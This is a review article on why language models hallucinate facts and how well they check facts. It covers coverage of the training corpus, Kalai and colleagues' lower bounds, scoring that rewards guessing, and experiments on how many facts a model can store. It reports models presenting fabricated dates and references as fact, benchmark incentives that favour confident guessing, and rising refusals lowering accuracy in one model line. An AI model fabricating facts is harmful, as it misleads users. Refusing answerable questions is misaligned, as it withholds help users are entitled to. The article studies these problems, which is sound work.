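# Factual recall errors in language models: training-data coverage and the ability to check facts

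## The question: training text, stored facts and fact-checking

Large language models are computer programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on them, and people ask these chatbots factual questions much as they would use a search engine or an encyclopedia. Many of the answers are right, but some are false and written just as fluently and confidently. Researchers call these false answers hallucinations. Models from different developers differ in how often they hallucinate and in how well they detect false statements in text that someone else wrote.

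In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in the autumn. Suppose a user then asks a second model whether 3 July is correct. If the second model has the true date stored, it can reject the claim. If not, it has little to go on, because 3 July is as plausible a birthday as any other day.

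Catching the error therefore seems to depend on having learned the date, which in turn depends on the date having appeared in the training text. Model families may differ for the same reason. Those whose training text states more facts, and states them more often, would know more and so check facts better. This explanation is simple and plausible, but several others would lead to much the same pattern of results.

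### How a model comes to hold a fact

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. The result is a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training, the later stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, turns the base model into an assistant that answers some questions and declines others. Developers usually release models in model families, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemini, whose members share a training recipe and much of their data.

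During pretraining, sentences that contain a fact, such as a person's birthday, slightly change many of the model's weights. The trace the fact leaves, if any, is spread across those changes rather than stored as a separate record. Factual recall is answering a question from such traces, without search or documents, and a model "knows" a fact if it can do this reliably. Recall is hard for facts in the long tail, the many facts that each appear rarely in the corpus. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models of all sizes with questions about computer scientists. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably give the field and one genuine piece of work for a researcher with 10 to 50 citations.

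Looking a fact up is a different ability from recalling it. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues test the two on separate sets of questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). GPT-5 mini got 16% of the recall questions right from its weights and 68% of the search questions right with a search tool. Stored knowledge still matters when search is available. The Alice AI Team at the Russian company Yandex points out in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) that hard questions can take several rounds of retrieval, that irrelevant material may pile up, and that knowledge of a field helps a model write a good query.

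### Errors about the world and errors about a document

The word "hallucination" covers two different faults. A model may state something false about the world, or it may misreport a document that the user supplied, for instance by adding a clause to a contract when summarising it. Researchers often call the first a failure of factuality and the second a failure of faithfulness. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the two separately, because a model can judge a claim about the world from its pretraining but must track a supplied document closely to be faithful to it. The two abilities can differ within a single model. In the FACTS tests, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62% on keeping to a supplied document and 31% on recall.

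Other labels are less stable. Kalai and colleagues call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or external reality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a later redefinition, under which an extrinsic hallucination is a response unsupported by the knowledge the model would be expected to have met in pretraining. Under that definition, a model that repeats a common falsehood from the web is arguably not hallucinating. Someone who asked for a birthday would still get the wrong date, so hallucination below means a false statement about the world that a model presents as fact. This excludes errors about supplied documents, because the document provides the fact and the errors depend much less on the training text.

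### Two links

Coverage means which facts a training corpus states, how often, and in how many different wordings. According to the coverage explanation, coverage affects what a model can recall, which in turn affects which errors it catches.

Yandex's report illustrates how facts can be missing from a model's training text. A small model with web search beat a larger one without it on short factual questions, so the answers were evidently online. The team gathered pages that contained the answers, confirmed through training runs that adding these pages raised scores, and looked for the pages in its own corpus. The final version of the corpus contained only 35% of them. Filters had removed another 24%, and the remaining 41% had never been in the raw collection.

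Including facts in the training text was not enough either. When the team mixed factual pages into a much larger corpus, longer training runs brought smaller gains than it expected, which it attributed to each useful fact making up a smaller share of the text. Part of its remedy was rewording, and one example retells the founding of Saint Petersburg in 1703 as a riverboat guide's commentary. The team's explanation is an interpretation, and a caution from *AFCS* (2026), which presents a method for generating training text around chosen facts, applies to it. Because coverage is a property of the corpus and recall is a property of the model, a rise in both is only indirect evidence that one causes the other.

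The second link concerns checkers, which are models used to judge whether another model's answer is correct. Much of the literature calls them "LLM judges". Sometimes the checker also sees a reference answer, a known correct answer to compare with. Closed-book checking is harder, as the checker has no reference answer, documents or search. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) warns that closed-book checkers may fail to tell correct answers from plausible fabrications. This would be expected if checking draws on stored facts.

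Recalling a fact and checking one are different skills. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, contrast the question "What is the capital of France?" with "Is Paris the capital of France?" A model can fail at checking by rejecting a true answer, such as Paris, or by accepting a false one, such as London. They trained models from four families on invented facts and found that the models could judge statements about a fact before they could produce the fact themselves. Checking may therefore need less training-data coverage than recall does. After further training on a changed answer, the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as well.

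### Rival explanations

Of the possible explanations, model size has the strongest statistical support. A model's size limits how much factual information it can store, and Li cites estimates of roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. (Fixing a founding year within a range of about 500 years takes some 9 bits.) Across 93 open models, Li found that parameter count accounts for 91% of the variance in accuracy, with each tenfold increase adding about 16 percentage points. If size alone determined accuracy, models of equal size from different families would know equally much, and the larger of two models would win on every subject. Differences in training-data coverage would instead let a smaller model win on some subjects and lose on others. In Yandex's comparison, its 80-billion-parameter model beat the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base on two tests of Russian facts (86.5% to 83.2%, and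 67.9% to 65.4%) but lost on English trivia (79.0% to 89.4%). The Russian margins are small and Yandex wrote those tests, but size alone cannot explain the reversal.

Some of the variation in scores that model size doesn't explain is between model families. In Li's data, 70-billion-parameter Llama models scored like models about four times as large, while a cluster of small Qwen models scored like models about a third of their size. Differences in either training-data coverage or post-training could explain this.

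A model may store a fact in its weights and still fail to recall it when a user asks. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested for storage by giving a model the Wikipedia passage leading up to a fact and checking whether it could supply the fact. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of 2,150 facts, but without intermediate reasoning they could not recall 25 to 33% of the facts under ordinary questioning. If such recall failures explain the differences between model families, two assistants that share a base model could differ widely, and base models from different families should be more alike than the finished assistants are. If training-data coverage explains the differences, they should already be present in the base models. Developers tend to favour Wikipedia as training text, so these facts are more likely than most to be stored,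 and the result may not hold for facts that appear on only two or three obscure pages.

Abstention, answering "I don't know" or "uncertain" instead of guessing, could also explain why some model families make fewer false statements than others. A cautious family makes fewer false statements without knowing more, and it may even appear to know less. Li found that accuracy in the Claude Opus line fell from 73.5% for version 4.6 to 61.9% for version 4.8 while refusals rose, and attributes the fall mostly to refusal policy. Requiring every model to answer should shrink the differences that come from caution but not those that come from coverage.

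Reasoning, the intermediate steps ("thinking") that many models write out before they answer, can help a checker find errors without knowledge of the particular fact. Qiu and colleagues planted two errors in a passage about a professor, changing one employer from Queen's University to McGill and moving the Central European University from "Budapest, Hungary" to "Prague, Hungary". Anyone who knows which country Prague is in can catch the second error, but catching the first requires knowledge of the professor's career. If reasoning explains why some model families check facts better, their advantage should appear on errors like the Prague one and shrink on isolated facts.

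How much reasoning improves recall depends on what is measured. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. Li compared 30 pairs of models, one with reasoning and one without, and found an average gain of 2.3 points, with no benefit on the most obscure questions. These results would be consistent if reasoning only helps models retrieve facts they have already stored.

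### Measuring recall and checking

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so it does not distinguish wrong answers from unanswered questions. The table illustrates this with figures for two models from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). The last row is calculated from the three above it.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
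| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Hallucination rate | 33% | 99% |

By this test, the two models know about the same amount, but they behave very differently when they don't know an answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures this difference with the hallucination rate, defined as the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. The first model's rate is therefore 26 / (26 + 52), or 33%. (Where graders allow partly correct answers, these also go into the denominator.) OpenAI uses the similar phrase "rate of hallucination" for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which would be 26% and 75% for the two models, so figures from the two sources are not comparable. A low hallucination rate also doesn't imply knowledge, since a model that never answers has a rate of zero.

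Evaluating a checker requires two numbers. The catch rate is the share of false statements it flags as false, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true statements it flags as false. For example, if two checkers each review 50 false birthdays and 50 true ones, and checker A flags 40 of the false dates and 10 of the true ones, its catch rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 20%. Checker B flags 45 of the false dates and 30 of the true ones, so its rates are 90% and 60%. B catches more errors but is the worse checker, because it also flags most of the true dates, which makes its flags weak evidence that a date is false.

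Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the catch rate gives A 60 points and B 30. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores checkers this way, using matched pairs of answers, one correct and one with a planted fault. Davidson and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of true statements accepted. This puts the same difference on another scale, where A gets 80%, B gets 65% and guessing gets 50%.

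Signal-detection theory separates a checker's sensitivity (how well it tells true from false) from its threshold (how readily it flags). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) for sensitivity and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] for the threshold, where *H* is the catch rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate, and *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve. Checker A has a sensitivity of 1.68 and a threshold of 0. Checker B has a sensitivity of 1.03 and a threshold of −0.77, which means it flags readily. The coverage explanation concerns sensitivity, whereas a family that differs only in caution should differ in threshold.

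Real checkers often err in the opposite direction from B. *SLMJury* (2026) found that 60 to 65% of the mistakes made by its three best small judges were wrong answers accepted as correct. Confusingly, the paper calls these mistakes "false positives" because its positive verdict is "correct".

Abstention also complicates fact-checking scores. Qiu and colleagues let models answer "uncertain" for half a point. On their English passages about real entities, GPT-5 Mini answered "uncertain" 56% of the time and scored 65%, with about 28 of those points coming from half-credits. When it gave a definite verdict, it was right about 84% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash almost never abstained and was right about 82% of the time, so it scored 82%. The gap between the overall scores is much wider than the difference in ability these figures support, but they do not show that GPT-5 Mini knows as much, because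 it may have given definite verdicts only on the easy passages.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Learning theory can show that some errors are unavoidable under stated assumptions, such as a minimum error rate for a base model due to facts that appear only once in training. It cannot explain why one real model family outperforms another. Training experiments can establish cause because the experimenter controls how often a fact appears in training, but they usually use invented facts and fairly small models. Studies of a model's internal workings can test whether recall and checking use the same stored information. Counts of facts in open corpora measure exposure to real facts, but frequent facts also tend to be famous, and famous facts may be easier for other reasons.

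Comparisons between model families address the question most directly but give the weakest evidence about cause, because families differ in nearly everything. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics. Model size and the number of published works on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality across 16 models from four families, and 74 to 94% within single families. The higher figures within families may mean that families also differ in something besides size, although some families had only three models. The study also uses the number of published works as a stand-in for training text, which nobody outside the companies can inspect.

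For the second link, models that know more facts may also catch more errors, but general ability could explain both. Errors that the checker and answerer share are stronger evidence, because a gap common to their training text would leave both without the same fact. The most direct test is to give the checker the correct answer and see whether its mistakes disappear. However, *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) documents that when the reference answer conflicts with what a judge has stored, the judge tends to follow its stored belief. A checker that still fails when given the correct answer may therefore have a false belief in its weights, which could also come from its training text.

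## What learning theory says about rare facts

Base models tend to produce a date when asked for a birthday that never appeared in their training text, even though they could reply that they don't know. Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that for one class of facts this follows from the statistics of pretraining, even if every sentence in the training text is true. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to questions and "I don't know" replies, and related it to the task of telling true statements from false ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

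### Arbitrary facts and calibration

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which cannot be inferred from patterns in the training text. For example, other people's birthdays do not help a model work out Adam Kalai's. By contrast, a model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read it anywhere. In the formal definition, each question has a fixed set of possible answers, such as the 365 possible birthdays (ignoring 29 February). The correct answer is chosen uniformly at random, independently for each question.

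The proof also relies on calibration, meaning that a predictor's probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to facts instead of words, so the statements that a model generates with a given probability should appear in real text with that probability, on average. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A forecaster who predicts the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, and so is a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays for someone it has never read about.

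### Estimating how many facts are missing

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, drawn independently from a larger source, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. We can use these single mentions to estimate how often the next statement from that source would be about someone new. If we take one of the 1,000 statements out at random and treat it as the next to arrive, its birthday is missing from the other 999 only if it was a single mention, which has a 200 in 1,000 chance. About 20% of further statements should therefore be about new people.

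This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which builds on an idea of Alan Turing's. Kalai and colleagues call the quantity behind it the singleton rate: the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples. (Kalai and Vempala's name for it is the monofact rate.)

A calibrated base model produces birthdays for people outside its corpus about as often as the source does, which is 20% of the time here. It has no information about those dates, so it gets one in 365 right. False birthdays then make up 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, of its output. The full theorem for arbitrary facts subtracts some correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

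hallucination rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *s* is the singleton rate, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 here), *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures the departure from calibration. If *s* is 20% and *δ* is zero, 100 million birthday statements give a minimum of 18.0%. A million give only 7.7%, because the estimate is less certain. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no higher than roughly the singleton rate, so these assumptions cannot yield a much higher minimum.

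The constructed model memorises every answer in its training text, including those that appear only once, and errs only on answers it never saw. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that models must get single mentions wrong. Single mentions matter because they indicate how many answers the model never saw. The rate also applies to questions asked with the same frequencies as in the training text, where famous people come up often. Users who mostly ask about obscure people would see more errors.

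The 20% figure is Kalai and colleagues' illustration, not a measurement of a real corpus. Capitals of countries are at the other extreme. The web repeats them so often that their singleton rate is near zero, so the theorem gives no useful minimum error rate, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles fit the pattern less well. Most publications appear in several places, such as a journal's site, the author's CV and other papers' bibliographies, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a cause. Errors above the minimum don't contradict the theorem, but this case shows that gaps in the training text cannot account for every false statement.

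Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained the models on samples of 10,000 film facts (actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year) and varied how often facts repeated. As the singleton rate went from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The theorem allows the hallucination rate to rise more slowly than the singleton rate because the models also became less calibrated. The effect's strength varied by model type, so a singleton rate cannot be converted directly into an expected error rate.

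### From generating a reply to classifying one

The 2025 paper's main contribution is a reduction, a proof that one task is at least as hard as another. It shows that generating valid replies is at least as hard as answering the question "Is it valid?" about given replies, by turning any language model into a classifier:

1. Sort the plausible replies to each question into valid and false ones. For a birthday, the valid replies are the true date and "I don't know", and the false ones are the other 364 dates.
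2. Build a test. Half of its items pair a question with a reply drawn from the training text, which the proof assumes to be valid. The other half pair a question with a false reply picked at random.
3. Look up the probability that the model gives to each reply. Label the reply valid if this exceeds 1/364 (one divided by the number of false replies), and false otherwise.
4. Count the wrong labels.

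The result is the inequality

*G* ≥ 2*M* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

with these symbols:

- *G* is the generative error rate, the probability that the model's own reply is false.
- *M* is the misclassification rate, the share of test items that receive the wrong label.
- *V* is the number of valid replies to a question (2 for a birthday) and *E* the number of false ones (364). If questions differ, *V* is the largest such number and *E* the smallest.
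- *δ* is the gap between two probabilities: that a reply from the model lies above the threshold, and that a reply from the training text does. It is zero for a calibrated model.

The proof treats the two kinds of wrong label separately. The first kind is a false reply above the threshold, which the classifier wrongly accepts. Because false replies are selected at random, it has a weight of at most 1/(2*E*) in the test for its question, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/*E*. It therefore adds at least twice as much to *G* as to *M*.

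The classifier also wrongly rejects valid replies below the threshold. If these make up a share *b* of the training text, they add *b*/2 to *M*. Because the model is calibrated, it must put at least *b* − *δ* of its own output below the threshold. Valid replies can make up at most *V*/*E* of that, since there are at most *V* of them per question and each has a probability of at most 1/*E*. False replies must make up the rest, so they add at least *b* − *δ* − *V*/*E* to *G*. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

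If the model never saw a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly, each date gets 1/365. This is just under the threshold, so the classifier labels every date false. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about the true one, so *M* is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The model's answers are false 99.7% of the time, which satisfies the inequality because the right-hand side is 99.5%.

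Rearranging the inequality gives *M* ≤ (*G* + *V*/*E* + *δ*)/2. A model with a generative error rate of 4% and a *δ* of 1% can mislabel at most 2.8% of the birthday test. A model that generates few errors therefore assigns probabilities that separate true replies from random false ones well.

The converse does not hold, because a model can have a low *M* and still give many false answers. Suppose a model gives half its probability to the true date and half to one particular wrong date. Half of its answers are false, but the classifier accepts only one of the 364 false dates, so *M* is about 0.14%. This fits the finding by Davidson and colleagues that models could judge statements about a new fact before they could produce it.

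### What the reduction implies for fact-checking

The classifier and the generator use the same probabilities, so both do worse on a fact missing from the training text. In the proof, the classifier can do no better than chance on such facts because the true answer had no influence on the model and could just as well have been picked at random after training. The same argument applies to a model asked in words to check the fact. However long it reasons, it has no information about the answer, so closed-book checking amounts to guessing.

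For facts that the text does state, the theory offers no matching guarantee that a model will judge well when asked in words. The classifier in the proof is an external calculation on the model's probabilities, and setting its threshold requires knowing how many false replies exist. A model acting as a checker instead has to write "correct" or "incorrect", and each of those words has its own probability, which post-training can raise or lower. Kalai and colleagues note that language-model judges make mistakes even in mathematics, sometimes accepting long answers that are wrong.

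The test in the proof is also easier than real checking, because it uses randomly chosen false replies. In the two-date example, the classifier accepts only one false date, the one that the model itself gives half the time. A real checker is mostly given errors that another model was likely to produce. If the two models learned from similar text, the checker may also rate those errors as likely.

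### Assumptions and objections

The proof assumes idealised training text in which every statement is true, the examples are independent draws from one source, and each fact has a single wording. Kalai and colleagues expect errors and varied wording in real text to make hallucination more common. Kalai and Vempala allow that other complications, such as documents containing several facts, might make it less common. The estimate also relies on the draws being independent, but developers delete duplicate pages. This can make a much-repeated fact look like a single mention, so counting single mentions in a cleaned corpus could overstate how much is missing. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the 2023 version defines a "fact" as anything the source might state, so a true statement that Wikipedia lacks would count as a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia.

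A model can get below the minimum hallucination rate by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that combines a list of questions and answers with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated, because it abstains far more often than people do in ordinary text. Adding "I don't know" replies to the pretraining text would not produce such a model, because a calibrated model would abstain only as often as such replies appear in the text and guess the rest of the time.

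A model that gives up calibration can still hallucinate. Das and Srivastava define a model's innovation as the probability it assigns to statements outside its training data. They prove, under most of the 2023 assumptions, that a model with any innovation will very probably hallucinate, and that more training data alone does not prevent this. Moving probability away from unseen statements does help. Miao and Kearns did this by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which made their models overconfident about the repeated facts. Hallucination fell by up to 40% while the singleton rate stayed the same.

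How far the theorem applies to chatbots depends on whether they are calibrated. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero. If *δ* is not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all replies above the threshold by some factor close to one, and rescaling the rest to compensate, would improve the model's predictions, so training has not yet reached its optimum. Post-training has other goals. OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so after it. The minimum therefore applies to base models. An assistant can fall below it, but only by saying less, unless post-training supplies the missing facts.

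Many real facts are partly predictable, which is perhaps the most important objection for fact-checking. Kalai and Vempala's running example is what somebody ate for lunch, when and where. They concede that the theorem loses its force if there are many "predictable eaters", who order the same thing every day, because a model could learn the habit and guess correctly. Similarly, a scientist's surname and university carry some information about nationality. A model can recall or check such facts better than chance without having read the answer, so a high score is weaker evidence that the training data covered them. Birthdays and other details that can't be inferred from the rest of the text make a cleaner test.

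### Why grading rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it lacks an answer. Kalai and colleagues also argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *q* of being right therefore earns *q* points on average, while abstaining earns zero. For example, guessing a birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit at most.

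A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, a guess earns *q* − *L*(1 − *q*) on average. This is more than zero only if

*q* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. The threshold rises to 75% with a 3-point penalty and 90% with a 9-point penalty. (The 2025 preprint misprints the 3-point penalty as 2.) A model that is 60% sure of a date should therefore answer under the 1-point penalty and abstain under the 3-point one. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust its caution to it.

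They tried this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with four leading models. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When the question did not mention scoring, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but correct answers also fell from 71% to 61%, so the more reliable version would have ranked lower on an ordinary leaderboard. With the penalty stated, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models. But stating the penalty did not by itself make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than never answering.

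The same scoring can understate how much a model can recall. When the question did not mention scoring, GPT-5-mini, the more cautious model, scored 16.0% and o4-mini scored 20.6%. When the question said that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini scored 20.2%.

*Incentives or Ontology (2025)* rejects the incentive argument on the grounds that a language model can only generate text, so it never chooses between answering and withholding an answer. But "I don't know" is also text, and training or instructions can make it more likely. The incentive argument only requires that models abstain more as the stated penalty rises, and in Kalai and colleagues' experiment they nearly always did. A better reason for doubt is that the experiment shows which behaviour the benchmarks reward but not how developers respond. It contains no case of a developer dropping a safeguard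 because it lowered a score. Developers also compete on largely the same benchmarks, so the incentive could more easily explain why guessing is common than why one model family guesses more than another.

### What the theory predicts for two model families

Singleton rates from different corpora are not directly comparable, because each rate applies to questions that resemble the corpus it came from. A model family trained only on celebrity biographies, each repeated many times, would have a singleton rate near zero, but its training data would cover very few people. For a shared set of questions, the relevant measure is how many of the answers each corpus contains.

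Suppose a test covers 1,000 birthdays, of which 900 appear in model family A's training corpus and 700 in family B's. Assume that both families retain everything in their corpora and must always answer. When checking dates, they are given equal numbers of true dates and random false ones. The table gives the results under these assumptions.

| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Birthdays stated in the corpus | 900 | 700 |
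| Correct when recalling the date | 90% | 70% |
| Correct when checking a date | 95% | 85% |
| Catch rate minus false-alarm rate | 90 points | 70 points |

The gap in checking accuracy is half the gap in recall, because guessing is right half the time when checking a birthday but almost never when recalling one. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the catch rate removes the benefit of guessing, and under these assumptions the result equals the share of facts the family has stored. If real families show a much larger gap in checking than in recall, something other than coverage must be contributing.

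The theory also predicts that the gap should be wide for arbitrary facts that one corpus states and the other lacks, and should close for country capitals, which both corpora repeat, and for details that neither contains. Real models have limited capacity and may need to be trained on a fact many times to retain it, so either family could fall short of these figures even on birthdays that its corpus states.

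## Training experiments that control how often a fact appears

Models recall famous facts more easily than obscure ones, but Smith and colleagues concede that their comparison of topics cannot show whether frequency is the cause. Testing this requires pretraining experiments that vary how often a fact appears while holding model size fixed. Some research groups have run such experiments by training small models from scratch on invented people, while others have inserted new facts into the training of an existing model or retrained it on edited text.

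### How many facts fit in a model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people and trained small models on them. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work, in sentences drawn from 50 templates per attribute. The values are random, so the amount of information in each biography is known exactly.

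A value picked at random from *n* possibilities carries log₂ *n* bits. The invented calendar has 12 months of 28 days and spans 200 years, which makes 67,200 possible birth dates, or 16.0 bits. The university (300 options) adds 8.2 bits, the employer (263) 8.0, the birth city (200) 7.6, the field of study (100) 6.6 and the pronoun 1. The city of work adds nothing because the employer determines it. The total is 47.6 bits per person, excluding the name.

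Allen-Zhu and Li use the probabilities that a trained model gives to the correct values to calculate how many bits it must have stored, then divide by the number of parameters to get its knowledge capacity per parameter. They count one exposure each time a fact appears in training, whatever the wording. After 1,000 exposures per fact, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When storing the biographies required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned them almost perfectly. With only 100 exposures per fact, capacity was about 1 bit per parameter.

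Other text in the corpus made a larger difference. When seven-eighths of the training text was "junk" and the useful facts had 100 exposures each, the models stored a twentieth as much as they did from 100 exposures without junk. More exposures recovered most of this loss. The table applies these rates to a model with 7 billion parameters, 14 times the size of the largest one in the main experiments. The last column is the total bits divided by 47.6.

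| Exposures per fact | Junk share of text | Bits per parameter | Biographies that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | none | 2 | 294 million |
| 100 | none | 1 | 147 million |
| 1,000 | 7/8 | 0.77 | 113 million |
| 300 | 7/8 | 0.33 | 49 million |
| 100 | 7/8 | 0.05 | 7 million |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of 40 with no change in model size. Size limits how much a model can recall, and the training text largely determines how close the model gets to that limit. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text, similar to a web page's "wikipedia.org" label, cut the loss from junk text from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Two developers could therefore train models on the same facts, equally often, and get different amounts of recall.

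Model design can also cause a gap in recall that looks like a difference in training-data coverage. Llama and Mistral models use a component called a gated MLP in each layer. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, GPT-2 models stored about 1.3 times as much as models of this design when each fact appeared 100 times in training, but about the same amount when each fact appeared 1,000 times. A model family with this disadvantage would recall famous facts as well as other families but rarer facts less well, even if all of them had trained on the same text.

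### When the text contains more facts than fit

Adding facts to the training text can reduce the number a model recalls. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, found that when the facts in the training data contain more information than the model can store, accuracy drops below what its capacity would allow. Accuracy drops further when a few facts are very common and most are rare, as in real text.

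For example, suppose a model can store 1.6 million bits and each birth date takes 16, so it has room for 100,000 dates. If the corpus contains 200,000 dates, the model could store half of them perfectly and answer 50% of questions correctly. It could instead store 8 bits about every date, which would narrow each one down to about 260 candidates, and answer fewer than 1% correctly. Both options reduce the training loss, the measure of prediction error that pretraining minimises, by the same 1.6 million bits, so the training objective does not favour the one that yields more correct answers.

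*The Cost of Compression* (2026) tested overload on a larger model, Qwen3-8B, by teaching it invented facts through an adapter, a small set of added weights whose size the experimenter can choose. With few facts, the model made few errors. As the number grew, its error rate climbed towards the 90% expected from guessing among ten answers, and larger adapters delayed the climb. Other model families showed the same pattern, though their errors rose at different points. The adapter is only a substitute for a model's whole memory, because a model that learns facts in pretraining can use all its weights.

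Ye and colleagues remove facts from the training data to improve recall. Their method uses the training loss to choose which text to drop, so that fewer facts remain and their frequencies are more even. On a version of Wikipedia with annotated facts, a 110-million-parameter model trained this way memorised 1.3 times as many facts as under standard training, matching a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the full text.

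The comparison also implies that, under standard training, the larger model learned only about 1.3 times as many facts as the smaller one, despite having about 12 times the parameters. If capacity had been the larger model's main constraint, it should have learned many more. More likely, the training text repeated rare facts too few times, in which case pruning the same text could make a large model worse by removing facts it had the capacity to store. A small model, though, may recall fewer facts when its corpus contains more of them, which complicates comparisons between the small models of different families.

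### Learning and forgetting during pretraining

Capacity experiments measure what a model holds at the end of training. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed individual facts while training was under way. They used OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its training text and intermediate versions, known as checkpoints. The researchers resumed pretraining from several checkpoints and replaced part of the text with invented passages, including one about a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once. Others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, in either identical or paraphrased form. (In each step, the model processes one batch of text and then updates its weights.)

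After each exposure, the probability of the correct words jumped, then fell, quickly at first and more slowly later. A 7-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining was tested on facts in their original wording or in a close paraphrase. With each tenfold increase in the number of steps since the last exposure, it lost about 25% of the gain from identical passages and 21 to 23% of the gain from paraphrases.

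If a model sees a fact again before the gain from the previous exposure has faded, the fact's probability can build up until the model produces it. Chang and colleagues infer a learnability threshold, an interval between exposures beyond which a model never learns the fact, however long training continues. They estimate the threshold by extrapolating the forgetting curves and expect it to vary by type of fact, so their result is better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular cut-off.

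If the threshold exists, a fact's share of the text matters as well as its total count, because adding a large amount of unrelated text to a corpus lengthens the intervals between mentions of every fact. This would be consistent with the Yandex team's disappointing gains from longer training runs.

In the same experiment, checkpoints trained on 1.5 trillion tokens (pieces of text) gained no more from each exposure to a fact than those trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues therefore suggest that larger corpora help mainly by presenting more facts often enough to be learned, which supports the coverage explanation. But the 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than a 1-billion-parameter one, so model size also helps in a way that is separate from storage space.

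### Repetition and rewording

Researchers have disagreed about how much a repeated fact needs to be reworded. An earlier part of Allen-Zhu and Li's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), reports a large effect. They pretrained models on biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about some of the people, and then asked about the others. Models trained on one fixed biography per person answered 9.7% of these questions correctly, compared with 96.6% for models trained on five wordings per person with the sentences shuffled. Models trained on one biography per person could memorise the text word for word and still fail to answer questions about it. Based on such results, Allen-Zhu and Li advise developers to have small models rewrite pretraining text.

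Chang and colleagues found much less benefit from paraphrasing. Repeating identical passages produced larger immediate gains but faster forgetting, and by the end of the experiment it had worked about as well as paraphrasing.

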